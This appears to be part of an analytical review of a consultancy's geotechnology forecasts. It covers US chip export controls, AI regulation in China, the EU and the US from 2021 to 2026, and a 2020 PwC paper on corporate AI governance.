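Triolo argues that a Chinese chip factory has little reason to try an unproven Chinese machine when it can buy American ones. Once Washington forbids those sales, the factory has to work with local suppliers and help them improve. He says every restricted factory becomes a "technology incubator" for Chinese toolmakers, some of which now compete with American companies outside China.

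He would move the control threshold for processors to 3 or 2 nm and lift all controls on memory chips. He would also set up a permanent panel of industry experts to review the limits, which would give chip companies a formal say in which chips they may sell.

The essay is strong on the controls' costs but unconvincing on their benefits. Triolo asks what the controls have slowed and says officials have no clear answer. But he gives one himself when he complains that the controls have slowed innovation and expansion at YMTC and CXMT, worsening a worldwide shortage of memory chips. He regards the slowdown as damage to the AI industry, but a supporter of the controls would consider it a success.

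He also blames the controls for China's limits on rare earths, and expects those limits to constrain American action against China for at least a decade. Chip controls can't be the only cause, since Beijing announced the April 2025 licence requirements two days after Trump's worldwide tariffs. The November 2026 rule is early evidence against his prediction. Washington issued it during the truce, days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, and Beijing promised "necessary measures" in response, according to Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*.

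By contrast, McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the US should keep its controls. Other writers question whether the controls caused China's drive for self-reliance. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, told Michigan Public (2025) that Beijing had been trying to build its own chip industry for over a decade. It had also recently told Chinese companies not to buy certain American chips, which is hard to explain if a ban on those chips drives its push for self-reliance. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes the Chinese government as wanting both American chips and its own chip industry.

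Miller's dates are correct, since China set up its national chip fund in 2014, five years before the US put Huawei on the Entity List. But they don't refute Triolo's argument about factories. Beijing wanted a domestic industry in 2014 and had limited success, partly because Chinese companies preferred foreign products. American controls took that choice away and so gave Chinese toolmakers demanding customers, which are much harder for a government to provide than research funding.

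The two sides are therefore less opposed than they sound. The 2020 report argued both that US pressure would spur China to build its own chip industry and that restrictions on manufacturing equipment would slow that effort. Later evidence fits this fairly well. China's chip industry has grown quickly, while its best AI models still trail American ones by months.

The case for export controls is strongest for chipmaking equipment. Chinese companies have no good substitute for EUV machines, and SMIC was about as far behind TSMC in 2023 as in 2020. The case is weaker for finished AI chips, which people can smuggle or rent. The opposite policy is to sell China older chips to keep it dependent, but Beijing can tell companies not to buy them.

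The value of a lead of several months depends on what the US does with it. Someone who expects AI to transform military power within a few years might accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s in exchange for that lead. Triolo doubts that AI will bring such a decisive advantage, so it looks like a bad trade to him. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group describes two paths for Washington, making technology deals with China or strictly enforcing the controls, and considers something in between more likely than either.

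## AI regulation in China, the EU and the US, 2021 to 2026

China, the EU and the US have taken different approaches to regulating what companies may do with AI. China has issued a series of narrow rules, the EU has passed one broad law, and the US Congress has passed no general AI law. The practice advises clients on all three, but its analysts have said much less in public about these rules than about advanced chips and the export controls that determine which companies can buy them.

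### China

Lu discussed China's campaign against its own technology companies, such as Alibaba and Didi, on the technology policy podcast Two Think Minimum. The listing for the episode, *Xiaomeng Lu on China's Tech Crackdown*, is dated 26 October 2021 and describes her career but not her argument. There appears to be no public transcript, so anyone checking her predictions would need the recording.

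Chinese regulators were by then turning to AI itself, building up their powers through "a series of more targeted AI regulations", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). Each new rule can draw on existing tools such as the algorithm registry, a government database in which companies file details of certain algorithms. Officials also gain experience before they draft a national AI law.

In July 2023 China announced rules for generative AI (systems that produce text or images). The rules cover every chatbot open to the public but exempt research and products for use abroad, as Confino (2023) reported. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly or in the file's metadata, according to GZERO Media.

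Lu does not appear to have commented publicly on any of these rules, which is surprising given her earlier consulting work. A foreign bank that wants to offer a chatbot to Chinese customers needs help with these rules, and clients may well have received such help privately.

### The EU

In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) describes the EU's AI Act as the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI systems in use. The Act regulates AI by risk, with stricter duties for systems that could do more harm.

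The practice's main public comment on the Act comes from Saxena, in the podcast with Citi from about May 2023. He explained that lawmakers had designed the Act around particular uses of AI. ChatGPT, which has no single use, became popular while they were still working on it, so they had to fit general chatbots in late. He expected the EU to finish the law "this year or certainly next year".

The EU passed the AI Act in 2024, as Saxena had predicted. The forecast could have failed, since France tried in late 2023 to weaken parts of the Act to help companies such as Mistral, its leading AI start-up. But it wasn't a bold forecast, because the European Commission had proposed the law in 2021 and the European elections of June 2024 gave lawmakers a deadline. Saxena didn't predict what the final text would require of companies that build chatbots, which mattered more to them than the date.

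The Act takes effect in stages, and after 2024 the main uncertainty was whether the EU would keep to its timetable. RANE, a competing risk consultancy, predicted in *The Fate of the EU's Ambitious AI Act* (July 2025) that internal and American pressure would force the EU to delay or amend the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed both delaying and amending it.

A similar public forecast from Eurasia Group's practice is hard to find, even from Reiners, its EU specialist. West did discuss European AI in October 2026, in *Could Chinese AI give Europe an edge?*, a video for the firm's media company, GZERO Media. The video's description doesn't mention the AI Act, but it presents China's open models as a possible way forward for Europe, because companies that run the models themselves have more control over data and security.

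### The US

In the same podcast, Saxena said a federal AI law had a "very low likelihood" because of gridlock in Congress. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was preparing a legislative framework. It never became law, and three and a half years later Congress has still not passed a general AI law. The forecast had no end date, so it could still turn out wrong, but it could have helped a company plan its compliance budget in 2023.

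Saxena added that American regulators could already act under existing laws. The Justice Department could pursue discrimination by AI systems, for example, and the Federal Trade Commission could pursue deception. He cautioned that only actual cases would show how effective these powers were.

The largest change came in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes this as having become a "de facto" licensing system by October. The administration had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covered.

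Saxena's forecast about Congress still held after the order, but a client who took the forecast to mean that Washington would leave AI models alone would have been surprised. Public comment on the order from West or her colleagues is hard to find, although an unpublished federal framework is an obvious reason to hire a policy specialist in Washington.

Lu's best-documented comment on American AI policy, from March 2025, is about lobbying. The Trump administration was preparing an AI Action Plan, a roadmap for federal policy, and had invited suggestions. OpenAI warned in a memo that DeepSeek showed that the American lead was narrow. The company wanted permission to train models on copyrighted material, protection from state AI laws and more export controls against Chinese competitors.

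Lu told GZERO Media that bringing up Chinese models was a "competitive play". DeepSeek and other open models were putting pressure on OpenAI to lower its prices. She thought Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, probably wanted government help with data, export restrictions and public contracts to strengthen the company's market position. She isn't quoted on the request about state laws.

Her reading is plausible, since all these requests would have helped OpenAI. Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, read the memo the same way. But a company can have a selfish reason for saying something true, and the American lead over China was in fact only a matter of months. In the same article, Cole McFaul of Georgetown University agreed with much of OpenAI's submission but worried that some of the most influential advocates had the most to gain.

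Lu's comment explains a motive and makes no prediction, so later events can't prove it right or wrong. It is some evidence of independence, because an analyst anxious to please the big AI companies would be unlikely to say it. But she is as sceptical of export restrictions here as in her criticism of the January 2025 chip rule, a position that suits chipmakers.

### The paper with PwC

The practice's most detailed public advice on governing AI is older than all of these rules. *Comprehensive AI governance needed now* (Bonduelle, Enkhtur et al.), which PwC published on 26 February 2020, sets out a framework for companies that use AI or build products with it. Five of its seven authors worked for PwC, and the other two were Triolo and Allison.

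They define AI governance as the practices and rules a company follows to handle data properly, check for flaws and make somebody accountable. They illustrate it with the fictional example of Mr Suzuki, a Japanese engineer whose small firm builds an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps people walk and uses AI to keep them balanced.

In the first version of the story, more than 100 young volunteers with sports or traffic injuries train the AI indoors. The first older person to try the exoskeleton is Mr Yoshida, who is 92. On his third test the ground is slightly wet. The machine reacts too quickly to his movements, and he overreacts, falls and breaks several ribs. The investors pull out. Suzuki followed the accepted process for developing robots, but nobody checked whether the AI would work for a different kind of person in different conditions.

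The paper then tells the story again, with Suzuki applying its four principles:

| Principle | What it asks of a company | What Suzuki does |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | Involve everyone who affects the product or is affected by it | Works with Yoshida, his doctor and the town's mayor |
| Open | Let those people see how the company manages the risks | Explains the risks, and what data he collects, to the family |
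| Proportional | Check more thoroughly where the technology is new or failure would be serious | Tests satellite positioning locally, but introduces the new knee sensors slowly |
| End-to-end | Keep checking from design until the product is retired | Monitors the exoskeleton in daily use |

Suzuki takes ten steps, including training the AI on varied images of the roads and pavements Yoshida will use and making the tasks harder gradually. He lets Yoshida decline to share his data, and he warns against conditions he hasn't tested, for example by writing "use on paved roads only". As a result, Yoshida is able to walk for four years.

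Proportionality is probably the hardest principle for a company to apply. Bonduelle and colleagues list seven factors that determine how strict the checks should be: how new the technology is, what the local society values, how private the data are, how many people a failure could affect, how severe the harm would be, how likely that harm is, and which governance tools exist. They present these as a formula but give the factors no weights, so two companies could enter the same facts and reach different answers.

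They argue for acting early because an accident, besides harming its victims, can cause a political backlash that slows investment in useful products too, as happened with nuclear power and genetic engineering. They say companies should build public trust before an accident, because most governance had so far come only after something went wrong.

That is a good reason for the industry to act, but a weaker one for any single company, because a careful company pays the full cost of its checks and a careless competitor's accident can still damage public trust in both. Bonduelle and colleagues also conceded that AI failures had so far done companies little lasting financial or reputational damage, though they expected this to change as regulators issued tighter laws.

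PwC had an obvious interest in the paper because it sells advice on AI governance, and the conclusion invites readers to use PwC's Responsible AI toolkit. The paper also describes a possible role for independent certifiers, work an accounting firm could sell. Triolo and Allison's employer sold analysis of regulation, so it could also gain from companies worrying about AI rules.

The main recommendations still hold up. Testing a product on the people and in the places it is meant for is standard good engineering practice, whoever recommends it. Matching the checks to the risk also has support from people with no commercial interest in it. Germany's data ethics commission had already proposed a five-level risk scale, and the AI Act regulates by level of risk, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

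The story is less convincing as proof that the framework prevents accidents, because even in the successful version, which is fictional, the most important safeguard comes after somebody gets hurt. Yoshida stumbles outside his doctor's office and knocks over a passer-by, who cuts his forehead. The doctor discovers that Yoshida's eyesight is failing only after this accident, and the mayor then creates a licence for exoskeleton wearers, with yearly physical and cognitive tests. Suzuki decides that next time he should plan his governance in advance.

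Companies have been slow to take the advice. PwC's *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (2026) reports that six years after the paper, only 51% of companies in its survey of chief executives had formalised their approach to AI risk. PwC benefits from a low figure, because the other 49% are potential customers. But *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026), by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, reports a similar problem among companies that build AI. Their reporting standards are inconsistent, and they more often put speed ahead of safety, according to the report.

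Golbin Blumenfeld of PwC, apparently the paper's co-author Ilana Golbin, told Tech Brew (2024) that new regulations and news coverage of "public failures" tend to prompt organizations to act, although she had recently seen more awareness grow from within. The paper urged companies to act before such laws and accidents, but if she is right, they mostly wait for them.

### Compliance risk and severe risk

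Of the practice's forecasts for the three jurisdictions, only Saxena's for the EU and the US were specific enough to test, and both have held up. They predicted a demanding new law in the EU and none in the US, so they show no bias towards the lighter rules that technology clients would prefer. But two forecasts from one podcast are a very small sample. The practice has said least in public about Chinese AI rules, where Lu's experience should give it the greatest advantage over competitors.

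Nearly all of this work treats AI as a source of legal, commercial or reputational trouble for companies. It contains very little about severe risks, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or AI systems that people can no longer control. The PwC paper states that badly designed AI could kill people, but it focuses on failures of individual products and mentions "killer robots" only as an example of public fears.

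Saxena came closest to discussing harm to society as a whole. He thought generative AI would very likely speed up disinformation and cybercrime, and that the 2024 elections would show how far it could destabilise democracies. Fakes did appear, including a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024. But Saxena didn't say how much disruption would count as destabilising, so it is hard to judge whether his warning was right.

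Eurasia Group as a whole has said more than its geotechnology practice. *The Geopolitics of AI* (2023) presents proposals for heading off systemic risks to global stability, but these are Bremmer's ideas, not the practice's. The firm also gives plenty of attention to market risk. *AI eats its users*, from its Top Risks list for 2026, warns that AI could not meet investors' expectations in the short term.

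The practice's focus makes commercial sense, because a hedge fund can trade on a delayed regulation but can do little with a small chance of catastrophe at an unknown date. The practice may also cover severe risks in its private notes.

The June 2026 order makes this focus harder to defend. Officials have little reason to examine a model before release unless they think releasing it could do serious harm. If their tests find such a danger, the developer and every company waiting to use the model may face a delay. To forecast those delays, analysts now need to judge how dangerous the models are.
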